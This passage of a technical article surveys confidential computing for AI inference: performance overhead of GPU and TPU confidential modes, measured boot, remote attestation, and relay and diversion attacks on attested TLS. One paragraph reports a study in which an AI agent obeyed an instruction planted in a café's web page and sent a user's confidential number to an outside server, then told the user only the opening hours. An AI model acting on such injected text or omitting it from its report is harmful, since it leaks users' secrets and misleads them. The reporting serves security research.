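The speed of the copy hardly matters for a prompt, because transfers of 64 kilobytes or less take three to six microseconds, almost all of it spent setting up the cipher. It does matter when loading a model. In separate tests, Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second, compared with about 52 in normal mode. At the slower speeds, a 120-gigabyte model takes at least 12 seconds to load instead of a little over two.

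The key-value cache stays in the GPU's memory while the model computes. After each step, the GPU encrypts the new token's ID and writes it to a bounce buffer. The driver decrypts it in private memory, and the engine converts it to text, encrypts the text with TLS and puts it on a shared page for the network card. The host handles every copy, but only as ciphertext. A 500-token response repeats this process about 500 times.

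A model that is too large for one GPU, or too slow on one, runs on several GPUs that exchange partial results at every layer. These results are computed from the prompt, so they need the same protection as the prompt.

### Google's confidential TPU

Google runs much of its AI on its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs). Private AI Compute, its service for AI requests from Pixel phones, launched in 2025 on hardened TPU servers without shell access. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the phones reached these servers through intermediary AMD servers that used SEV-SNP. The TPUs had no equivalent of Nvidia's confidential mode.

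*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced the 8tx, a TPU system for confidential computing, on 9 November 2026. AMD describes the 8tx as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026). Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, listed the system as "Coming soon", so it was not yet on general sale at that point.

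The 8tx's host is an AMD EPYC processor, which prepares data for the TPUs and manages communication with them. AMD's SEV extends the protected environment to the TPUs, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. SEV checks each TPU's identity and security settings, then gives the TPU direct access to protected memory, which should make bounce buffers unnecessary. AMD says prompts and model parameters stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, while hardware isolation protects them on the TPU.

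Google has not explained why it chose an AMD processor to host the 8tx, when its own Axion processor hosts its other eighth-generation TPUs. TechRadar infers that Google wanted a processor whose security it had already examined. Google lists confidential virtual machines only on AMD and Intel processors, and AMD says Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. TechRadar's explanation is a plausible reason for passing over Axion, but Google could have chosen Intel for the same reason.

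Google claims a "near-zero" performance penalty for the 8tx but has published no measurements that would let others check the claim. Important security details are also missing. TechRadar mentions SEV but doesn't specify which version the system uses. These details will matter more if Google goes ahead with its plan to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centres.

### What the host and insiders can still do

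The processor protects everything inside the virtual machine equally, including a program that leaks prompts. It also doesn't stop an administrator who has a way into the virtual machine. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Kubernetes administrator can use the standard command "kubectl exec" to open a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine.

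The EnclaveX system gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed a separate check from the one on the virtual machine. It also disables memory dumps in the virtual machine's operating system, so that an administrator who gets in cannot copy the application's memory. That memory has no extra encryption inside the virtual machine, so the protection depends on the operating system enforcing the block. An operator that has removed remote command lines, as Apple has, does not have to rely on such a block.

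The host can also try to attack the virtual machine through the interfaces they share. It supplies network packets, disk contents and answers to system requests, any of which it can falsify. A bug in the software that reads them could let the host break into the virtual machine, so developers have to treat everything from the host as hostile.

Even without breaking in, the host can see how much data passes and when. If the engine sends each token as soon as it is ready, the host can count the tokens and estimate the length of each word from packet sizes. The operator can pad packets to a fixed size, which adds traffic, or send tokens in groups, which makes the response arrive less smoothly.

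The host can stop the virtual machine at any time, or slow it down by withholding processor time. Schambach and colleagues leave denial of service out of their threat model because anyone who controls the infrastructure can easily deny service. They also exclude side-channel attacks, which, like physical attacks, can defeat the hardware protection.

### Four sets of measurements

Four research groups have measured the overhead that confidential mode adds to inference, with very different results. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich rented an H100 from Microsoft Azure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) reports tests on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. Schambach and colleagues tested EnclaveX on an H200, and Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200s.

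The table gives the loss in throughput (tokens per second) as a share of the throughput of an ordinary virtual machine with the GPU in normal mode. The named engines, vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, are all widely used.

| Study | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD host | Llama 2 7B on vLLM, various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
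| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Intel TDX | Llama 3.1 8B on TensorRT-LLM, batches of 1–64, 128 tokens in and out | About 26–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
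| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B on modified SGLang, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 on modified SGLang, 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | As for four B200s | 2.8–3.6% |

Two of these studies report larger percentages. Wang and colleagues give 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the throughput gap by the confidential machine's throughput. This gives the extra capacity an operator needs to serve the same load, which is always more than the share of throughput lost.

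Schambach and colleagues report a throughput gap of 35.0 to 62.8% without saying what they divided by. In the same tests, the time between tokens rose by at most 73.9%. It would have risen by about 170% if throughput had fallen by 62.8%, so they probably used the same method as Wang and colleagues. The table's range of 26 to 39% depends on that inference. Their statement that EnclaveX adds no overhead is also easy to misunderstand, because the baseline is a virtual machine and GPU already in confidential mode.

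The server in the test by Wang and colleagues seems to have been overloaded. The paper labels time to first token in seconds, which would mean that Mistral-7B users waited 280 seconds in normal mode and 341 in confidential mode. Such delays would come mostly from queueing. The throughput loss is more reliable, because it was similar in a second test that kept a fixed number of requests in progress.

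That second test shows how a moderate loss of throughput can cause a long delay. With 32 Qwen3 requests in progress, the confidential machine had reached its limit but the ordinary one had not. The median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential machine and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. At 40 and 50 requests, when both were close to their limits, the difference shrank to about 10%.

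Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed tests, using the same server and disks in both modes. Both work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, has a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing slows inference only slightly, but they published their worst results along with their best. Their "under 1%" figure for one GPU comes from a test with short requests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and response length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%.

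### A fixed cost for each command

These results differ mainly because of how the cost grows with the load. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU a command to run one routine takes 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The encrypted command channel therefore adds about 12 microseconds per command, regardless of how much work the command starts.

They then ran the model Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with vLLM, which processed eight requests at once. The machine produced 1,772 tokens a second in normal mode and 1,179 in confidential mode. Each step of the model produces one token for each request, so the time per step was:

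- normal mode: 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds = 4.51 milliseconds
- confidential mode: 8 ÷ 1,179 seconds = 6.79 milliseconds

The extra 2.28 milliseconds corresponds to about 185 commands at 12 microseconds each. vLLM sends roughly that many per step because it divides the step at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to the earlier ones. The step became 50% longer, and throughput fell by a third.

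A larger batch gives the GPU more work per step but about the same number of commands. If the step took 15 milliseconds in normal mode, the same added 2.28 milliseconds would lengthen it by only 15%. This is why Chrapek et al. and Schambach et al. also saw the penalty shrink as batches grew.

An operator can reduce the number of commands with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU routines that a single command replays. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model and sends 181 commands per step. Without a graph, a step took 2.64 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.36 in confidential mode. With the whole step in one graph, the times were 2.50 and 2.59.

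At 12 microseconds each, 181 commands account for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that confidential mode added without the graph, so the simple formula can underestimate the delay. The delay per command also rose to about 31 microseconds on the eight-GPU machine. The formula also doesn't explain why Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of less than 8% with vLLM on an H100, while Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of a third with a later version on a B200. The two studies differ in GPU, host processor, software and load, and neither isolates the reason.

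### A cost for each byte between GPUs

Models that run on several GPUs also pay for encrypted NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured the operation that combines partial results from all the GPUs, called all-reduce, on four B200s. Its speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second with encryption. (The paper prints this as a 10% loss, but the two speeds give 16%.)

At these speeds, exchanging one gigabyte takes 6.4 milliseconds instead of 5.4, which is 19% longer. Doubling the batch size doubles the data and both times. If the exchange takes up a fifth of each step, the whole step becomes nearly 4% longer, and a larger batch does not reduce that percentage increase.

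An operator can reduce this loss by exchanging less data. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% when they split MiniMax-M2.7 across eight GPUs but only 1.5% with four, which delivered 94% of the eight GPUs' throughput. The exchange is largest while the model processes the prompt and small for each new token, so the percentage loss is lower for longer responses. With a 1,024-token prompt on eight GPUs, it fell from 14.4% for 256-token responses to 1.1% for 2,048-token ones. The 1.1% figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same test gave about 3%.

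The 1 to 3% range therefore applies to long responses on well-configured software. A service that reads long documents and returns one-word labels would probably lose more performance. Training exchanges far more data between GPUs than inference does, and the eight-GPU training runs took 11 to 24% longer in confidential mode.

### Why standard software loses a third of its speed

Inference engines normally keep the GPU busy by having the main processor copy back the previous tokens and prepare further work while the GPU computes the next step. In confidential mode, the driver has to finish the encrypted copy before the engine can continue, so the GPU waits after every step.

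Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilization drop from 74% to 57% and the time per token rise from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds with 64 concurrent requests on standard SGLang. The GPU drew less power because it was idle more often. One model lost only 2 to 3% because its design already rules out the overlap.

Their main fix moves the copy to a separate thread so that the engine can keep working in the meantime. On a single GPU, this cut the time per token from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode. The popular engines did not yet include the change by default, so an operator who only switches on confidential mode should expect a throughput loss closer to 35% than to 1%, and would need about 50% more GPUs to serve the same customers.

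Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's profiler and fine-grained timers because they could leak information about protected memory. Some engines use those timers to choose the fastest version of each routine, and may choose a slow one if the readings are unreliable. Asad and Grunseid also had to replace the timer. Engineers who already work without a shell lose these diagnostic tools too. Nvidia's debug mode restores some of this visibility, so customers need to know that the machine handling their prompts is not in debug mode.

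Starting a confidential machine takes slightly longer too. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to produce and check the signed reports from the processor and the GPU when the checking service ran on the same server. EnclaveX's additional check of the application took another 0.015 seconds.

### Running small models without a GPU

A small model can run on the main processor alone, which avoids bounce buffers and the GPU's command channel. Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, ran Llama 2 7B on an Intel Xeon under TDX. Throughput and latency were 5.5 to 10.7% worse than on the same machine without virtualization. An ordinary virtual machine was 1.8 to 5.4% worse, so the security features caused only part of the slowdown.

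On a server with two processors, the penalty rose to 12–24%. Data crossing from one processor to the other needs encryption, and the TDX software did not follow instructions about which processor's memory to use.

The study found that, at Google Cloud's prices, tokens from a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as tokens from a confidential Xeon when the machine handled few requests at a time. The Xeon's price advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, or at smaller batch sizes when prompts were longer. Llama 2 7B is far smaller than the leading models, so the confidential Xeon mainly suits specialized tasks with little traffic.

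### Models that span several servers

All these GPU measurements come from single servers. Operators of large models often use several servers and normally let the network card read and write GPU memory directly. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the main processors and encrypted buffers at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of about 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without the restriction.

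This makes it harder to use the common arrangement where one group of servers processes prompts and another generates responses. The first group has to send the second the key-value cache, which can reach many gigabytes for long prompts. Asad and Grunseid describe this problem but did not measure it, so their low figures may not apply to services built this way.

The TDISP standard would let a confidential virtual machine give a GPU or network card access to its protected memory after checking the device's identity. Data could then move directly between devices without bounce buffers. TDISP needs combined support from the processor, the device and the driver, which the B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested did not have.

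## Proving which software a machine runs

A customer cannot tell from an ordinary network connection whether a machine is isolated from its host. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software can use remote attestation to check a report of the machine's measurements, signed with a key that the host does not control.

The verifier, whoever checks the report, compares the measurements in it with reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. The same process recurs throughout the TEE designs that *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) surveys.

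### Measured boot and the extend operation

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads the operating system's kernel, which then starts the other programs. Secure boot stops if a stage lacks a valid signature. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next and records it before handing over control, whatever its value. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) points out that measurement can expose malicious drivers that carry a valid signature. Similarly, an operator of a hosted AI service who signs a release containing a shell can get it past secure boot, but the release will have a different measurement.

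The record has to withstand tampering by software that runs later. The machine therefore keeps it in a register that no program can set to a chosen value. A program can only extend the register:

new value = hash(old value ‖ next measurement)

The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. The hash function turns any input into a fixed-length number, and nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output.

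The table shows a three-stage boot with made-up four-character hashes. (Intel's registers hold 48 bytes, or 96 hexadecimal characters.) In the altered boot, someone has replaced the kernel with one that opens a serial console.

| Stage | Approved boot: measurement | Approved boot: register afterwards | Altered boot: measurement | Altered boot: register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0000 | – | 0000 |
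| Firmware | a3f1 | hash(0000 ‖ a3f1) = 7c20 | a3f1 | hash(0000 ‖ a3f1) = 7c20 |
| Kernel | 5be8 | hash(7c20 ‖ 5be8) = e94d | d072 | hash(7c20 ‖ d072) = 41ae |
| Inference engine | 18c6 | hash(e94d ‖ 18c6) = 2fb7 | 18c6 | hash(41ae ‖ 18c6) = 9d33 |

The inference engine is identical in both boots, but the final values differ because each value depends on everything before it. The altered kernel cannot avoid being measured, since the firmware measured it before it ran. It could falsify the next stage's measurement by recording 18c6 and starting a different program. But to reach the approved value, 2fb7, it would have to find a measurement that produces 2fb7 when joined to 41ae and hashed, which is infeasible with hashes of realistic length.

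The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the signed register, the log is complete, and the entry d072 points to the kernel. Linux can continue this log after startup by measuring files as programs open them. Imamura notes that a verifier can then accept a range of program versions, or reject library versions with known vulnerabilities.

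Firmware is the first software to run in a confidential virtual machine, so no earlier software can measure it. Instead, the processor hashes the initial contents of memory at launch. Intel TDX provides four registers that software can extend with measurements of later stages. Virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP can record these measurements in a virtual version of the TPM security chip, isolated from the hypervisor and the virtual machine's own operating system.

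### From a register to a signed report

The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the machine includes the nonce in its report. Without the nonce, the host could save a genuine report from approved software, restart the machine with different software and send the old report to every customer. On Intel processors, the nonce goes into a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill. The same field can hold the hash of an encryption key, which ties the report to the customer's connection.

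The report is then signed with a key that the host cannot use. Under TDX, the virtual machine gets an unsigned report from the TDX module and passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a protected program on the host. According to Schambach and colleagues, this program signs the report with an attestation key, which is authenticated with the processor's own certified key.

The verifier follows a chain of certificates, each a signed statement about a key, from the attestation key back to the chipmaker's root key. It must already hold the correct root certificate, because an attacker could invent a whole chain, including its root. The chipmaker's key is called the root of trust because the other checks depend on it being trustworthy. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge reports, so a careful verifier also checks whether the chipmaker has revoked any certificate in the chain.

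Outdated processor firmware with a known security hole can still sign valid reports. Each report therefore includes security version numbers, and the verifier rejects reports with numbers below a minimum. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from staff at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, lists further fields to inspect. One shows whether the virtual machine is in debug mode, which lets the host read its private memory even if the signature is genuine and the software measurements are as expected.

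These rules and the reference values make up the verification policy. A pass means only that the machine met the policy, which may omit some checks. When Schambach and colleagues timed attestation, for instance, they skipped the function that verifies Intel's signature because their pre-production processor used a different root key. They also ignored GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognize. Those omissions were harmless in a speed test, but a live service that made them could accept a forged report.

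### What an AI service has to measure

Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access unencrypted prompts, responses, model weights (the model's parameters) or the key-value cache to be inside the attested boundary. The launch measurement alone rarely covers all of these components. *Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the attestation of confidential virtual machines for covering only measurements taken at boot.

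Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from the company's own version of Kubernetes, which packages each program with its libraries in a container and starts containers after the virtual machine has booted. Two groups of containers on the same machine therefore produce the same attestation even if they run different programs. A verifier that checked only the launch measurement would accept both the approved container and one that copied prompts.

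Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes how one provider of open-weight models extends the chain. The processor's measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's command line, a string of settings that the kernel receives when it starts. These settings need measuring because on Linux they can turn on a serial console or a debugger. Tinfoil also puts the hash of a configuration file on the command line. The file lists the container images and the model, so the measured hash fixes them too, and the startup program checks that the file on disk matches the hash.

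Confidential Containers, an open-source project, uses a separate field in the report for the hash of a policy that lists the permitted container images. The host supplies the policy and sets the field at launch. Software inside the virtual machine rejects any policy that does not match this hash. A dishonest host could supply a permissive policy and set the field to match, but the verifier would then see the wrong hash in the report.

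The hash of a container image does not cover the settings of the inference engine inside it. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) run the vLLM engine with a setting that prevents other requests in a batch from affecting a response. An operator could turn off such a setting, or turn on request logging, without changing the image. Their system also attests each container's startup command and the disks it can use.

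Model weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and the machine loads them after boot. Tinfoil uses a Linux feature called dm-verity, which hashes every block of a disk, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one root hash remains. The configuration file contains that root hash. The kernel checks each block when reading it, so the machine does not have to hash the whole disk before starting. According to Tinfoil (2026), the read fails with an error if the weights have changed. Shiina and colleagues instead check complete files against a list of hashes before vLLM loads them. Without such a check, an operator could serve a cheaper or altered model from a machine that otherwise passed attestation.

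Attestation can protect the owner of the model weights as well as the customer. In Confidential AI's system, a developer can hand over an encrypted model, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine that has proved which program it runs and with which settings.

### Tying the GPU's evidence to the processor's

A GPU in confidential mode produces its own report, signed with an attestation key that it generates at startup. An identity key built into the chip signs the attestation key. The verifier follows the chain of certificates back to Nvidia, uses an Nvidia service to check whether any have been revoked, and compares the GPU's firmware and driver measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

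Genuine reports from a processor and a GPU do not prove that the two are working together. A dishonest host could process prompts on an ordinary GPU and forward the verifier's challenge to a confidential GPU in another rack. *CCxTrust* (2024) describes a similar attack that combines separate reports from a TEE and a TPM. Using the same nonce for both reports shows that they are fresh, but it does not prove that the devices are working together, because the host can forward the nonce.

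Software inside the confidential virtual machine is better placed to check the GPU, because its driver sets up the encrypted session with it. *C8s* (2026), a paper on confidential Kubernetes, therefore makes trust in the GPU depend on the processor. Tinfoil runs a program at boot that checks each GPU and stops the boot if the check fails. Shiina and colleagues use a similar program that prevents vLLM from starting if the check fails. The processor's report covers the checking program, so the client can verify the processor and rely on known code to have verified the GPU.

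The virtual machine can also pass on the GPU's evidence. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) binds the GPU's report into the field of the Intel report that software can fill, so that one signature covers both. Because software fills that field, the verifier must rely on the software's measurement to trust that the report came from the GPU that will process the prompt.

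Kostal and colleagues propose a common format for combined results on Microsoft's cloud. An optional field records whether all the parts are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". A customer should release secrets only if every part is bound and trusted. Adding a GPU later would invalidate the result, so the machine must block such additions. The May 2026 draft also assumes that GPUs do not exchange confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink, so as written it does not fit large models that operators split across several GPUs in the usual way.

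### Solstone's check on the user's device

Solstone, a journal program from sol pbc, uses a small AI model to organize what its users write. The model can run on the user's own computer, but people with older machines can pay to run it on confidential hardware in Microsoft's cloud. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) explain on sol pbc's behalf how the program checks the server.

Before it sends a login credential or any part of the journal, the program requests evidence from the server. It verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, checks a fresh signed statement from the virtual TPM about what the machine booted, and checks the GPU's report against Nvidia's root certificates. It also reads the firmware level from the processor's certificate and rejects anything below a minimum. Another signed statement ties the encrypted session to the machine.

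The developers compile the reference values into each open-source release of the program. To approve a different server image, they have to ship everyone a new release, which users and researchers can inspect. They also publish the recipe for the server image and its boot file, so anyone can recompute the measurements that the image determines.

If any check fails, the program sends nothing and does not try another route. A program that fell back to an ordinary connection would let the host bypass attestation by making it fail.

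The company admits to gaps, including several in the check itself. The program accepts three families of AMD processor, although the service uses only one. The minimum firmware level it accepts is the one the company's machines reported during testing, which may not be AMD's newest. It does not check AMD's list of revoked certificates, so it would accept a report signed with a stolen key even after AMD had revoked the key's certificate.

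The evidence does not show where the machine is or whether it belongs to sol pbc. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of attestation, which certifies the processor and the software it launched but not its location. Someone with physical possession of a machine could move it somewhere less secure without changing the attestation report.

The server software has other gaps. One cache keeps recent prompts in memory until newer data displaces them or the machine restarts, and a second cache, for pictures, does not separate one user's journal from another's. No outsider has rebuilt the image or audited the design. The company plans to arrange both after closing the known gaps, and to record approved releases in a public log that it does not control.

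Compiled reference values also make it slow to withdraw a bad image. In the week of the announcement, sol pbc replaced a server image because its kernel and the model server's media-loading code each had a security flaw. While users updated, the old image stayed in service, and even an up-to-date program could connect to it.

### Who does the checking

Solstone's users depend on the program on their own device to verify reports. Tinfoil also verifies reports in the customer's software and rejects outside verification services as circular, since the customer would have to trust another remote machine. Users must still trust whoever wrote the client, often the same company that runs the service. A malicious update could skip the check, although outsiders could notice this if the code is open source. The client also still needs current information from the chipmaker, such as which certificates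 it has revoked.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways of checking attestation evidence for one product. For AMD machines, a proxy program in the customer's own network sends the nonce and checks the processor's evidence. It sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's verification service and checks the signature on the verdict. For Intel machines, the Intel Trust Authority service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy verifies.

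A customer who relies on an Intel processor already trusts Intel to have built it properly. A customer who uses Intel's verification service also trusts the people and computers that run the service and manage its signing key. Intel offers proof that the service's programs ran unmodified inside Intel's SGX enclaves, an older kind of TEE. This protects against a rogue administrator at the service, but the proof also depends on Intel hardware.

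Depending on an outside verification service can also cause outages. Intel (2026) warns that its service issues no token for a combined processor and GPU check if Nvidia's verification service is unavailable. Verifying the GPU locally avoids a live request to that service but still requires reference values and revocation data from Nvidia.

If the operator runs the check on its own ordinary server and shows the customer only the result, the customer has to trust the operator. The operator's software can safely do part of the checking if the customer can attest that software too. Tinfoil's client verifies only a router, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine and verifies each model's machine before forwarding a prompt. The router's code fixes which published software each model must use, so Tinfoil cannot change those requirements without changing the router's measurement. The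 customer can verify which code the router runs, but still has to trust that this code checks the other machines correctly.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

Imamura, drawing on a 2004 point by Sadeghi and Stüble, describes a program's hash as an identifier that guarantees nothing about what the program does. If the source code is open and the build is reproducible, a verifier can calculate the expected hash and study what the program does. If the program is secret, the developer supplies the expected hash, and the customer learns only that a program with that hash is running.

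Measurements also describe code as the machine loaded it, so an attacker who takes over a running program through a bug may leave every register unchanged. When sol pbc disclosed the two flaws in Solstone's old server image, that image still passed the program's check, which established only that the image was approved.

Approved code can disclose a secret even when nobody has broken into it. Shiina and colleagues showed this with an AI agent on a confidential machine with an H100 GPU. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number, told it not to share the number with outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to open a web address with the number in it. The agent did so, which sent the number to an outside server, and its reply to the user mentioned only the opening hours.

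## Encrypting a request to a verified machine and hiding whose it is

Attestation lets a client check which software a machine runs. The client then encrypts its prompt with a key tied to the machine's attestation report, so that only that machine can read the prompt, even though the operator controls the load balancers and networks in between. Some services also hide who sent each request, so that an attacker who has broken into a few machines cannot steer a chosen person's prompts to those machines.

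### Locking a request to an attested key

When a confidential virtual machine starts, software inside it generates a key pair. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt the result. The software puts a hash of the public key in the free field of the attestation report before the hardware signs it. The client then takes four steps:

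1. It checks the report's signature and measurements.
2. It hashes the public key it received and compares the result with the hash in the report.
3. It generates a random request key and encrypts the prompt with it.
4. It encrypts ("wraps") the request key with the machine's public key and sends both ciphertexts.

If the host substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches, and if it changes the hash, the signature check fails. The client still relies on the measured software to generate the key inside the TEE and never export it. Wrapping a short key for each machine lets the client encrypt a long prompt only once, even when it addresses several machines.

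In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the user's device encrypts the request key only for nodes whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log. The Secure Enclave in each node prevents anyone from copying the node's private key. The load balancers forward the prompt but cannot decrypt it.

### Attested TLS

Attested TLS adds the report to the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. The client and server each send a public value, g^x and g^y, and each combines the other's value with its own secret number to get g^xy. TLS derives the keys that encrypt the data from this shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees both public values cannot compute it. The server also signs the handshake with the private key for its certificate, so the client knows who sent g^y.

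Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on confidential data, used a typical version, described in *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina). For every connection, the client sent a 64-byte nonce and the protected machine generated a new signing key pair. The machine put the hash SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce) in the report's free field, which holds exactly 64 bytes, and attached the signed report to its certificate. The client recomputed the hash and checked the report. It skipped the standard certificate check because the machine normally signed its own certificate or got one from a private authority.

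PCC uses the attested key to decrypt the request, while attested TLS uses it only to sign the handshake and protects the data with a separate secret. A thief who later steals the TLS signing key therefore cannot decrypt recorded connections. A stolen PCC-style key would decrypt every recorded request wrapped to it, so machines should replace such keys often. The drawback of separating the signing key from the secret that protects the data is that a genuine attestation report can end up attached to the wrong connection.

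### Diversion attacks

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that attested TLS protocols check the server's software but not its identity.

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to an AI service in a particular data centre. An attacker on the network redirects the connection to a machine in a rented garage that runs the same program in a genuine TEE. The machine's attestation report passes every check, so the hospital sends the records to the garage, believing it has reached the data centre.

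The records are still inside a TEE, so the attack works only if the attacker controls the network path and has compromised that TEE. The TEE can be anywhere in the world, so the attacker can buy a server and take it apart without time pressure. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats diversion as a threat only if the connection ends at a machine open to physical attack, and proposes proof that the machine belongs to a known organisation.

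Checking an ordinary certificate alongside the attestation report may not be enough. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that both can be valid and still belong to different endpoints. It proposes TLSLatch, a system that ties the attestation to the state of the current connection at the receiving machine.

### Relay attacks and the seven binding methods

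Sardar later studied relay attacks with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, assuming that diversion had been fixed. In a relay attack, the attacker answers the client directly and presents a report obtained from a genuine machine.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes two versions of a relay attack. In the first, the report contains only the client's nonce, so the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine machine, collect a valid report and pass it to the client. The client then encrypts its data with keys the attacker also holds. The attacker doesn't have to steal a key or break a TEE. In the second, the report also contains the server's public key, so the attacker needs the matching private key to sign the handshake.

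The team used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of binding the report to the connection. The table combines Sardar's April slides with a later draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. The two documents place the same version of one standards draft in different rows, so it appears twice. A dash means neither document names a user.

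| Value in the report | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Earlier specification of Meta's Private Processing |
| Separate attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | An early version of an internet standards draft, according to the slides |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a test implementation from an industry group, Meta's updated specification |
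| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | The same version of that draft, according to the later document |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks, because none includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The attacker can see the nonces and the public key. TLS derives the early exporter from the client's first message, before the server has contributed anything, so anyone who sees that message can compute it unless the two sides already share a key.

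Miladinovic and colleagues define three levels of binding. Level 1 ties the report to g^xy, level 2 to the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and level 3 to the key that encrypts the client's data. Each level implies the ones below it. They say all the designs failed even level 1. Their proposed repair changes the server's signed handshake message and reaches level 2. They doubt that a report sent during the handshake can reach level 3, because the data key depends on handshake messages that the server has not yet sent.

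Meta's Private Processing handles AI features for WhatsApp. Trail of Bits had reviewed it without finding the relay attack, but the reviewers did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

### How serious the relay flaw is

The public vulnerability record for the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10. As reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the record covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and concerns relaying. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) blurred this by connecting the record with Meta and Contrast and describing the flaw as a diversion attack.

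The attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key from the TEE, through physical access to the server, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. The attacker must also intercept the client's connection. Because Cocos AI generates a new key for each connection, a stolen key is useful only briefly.

Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 with lower scores for several attacks on processors and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison is questionable because an attacker may need one of those hardware attacks to get the key. The researchers also count the original Cocos AI flaw three times in their list of 14 published advisories and include a Contrast bug involving swapped container images.

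They have a better argument about how a key can leak. Software in the virtual machine usually generates the TLS key, so a faulty source of random numbers could make it guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for instance, could return poor random numbers while signalling success. An operator may also install the key from outside, so that it was never only in the TEE. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that their protocol depended entirely on the secrecy of one key, and that attestation added no protection once that key leaked.

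### How vendors and the standards group responded

Cocos AI acknowledged the flaw in February 2026. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, later announced a redesign that reaches level 2. In August the company published two more critical advisories. It published one of them because its software could accept an AMD report whose free field was empty, and such a report is not bound to any key.

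Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks in July. Privasys, another vendor, switched to a different method in September. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable then.

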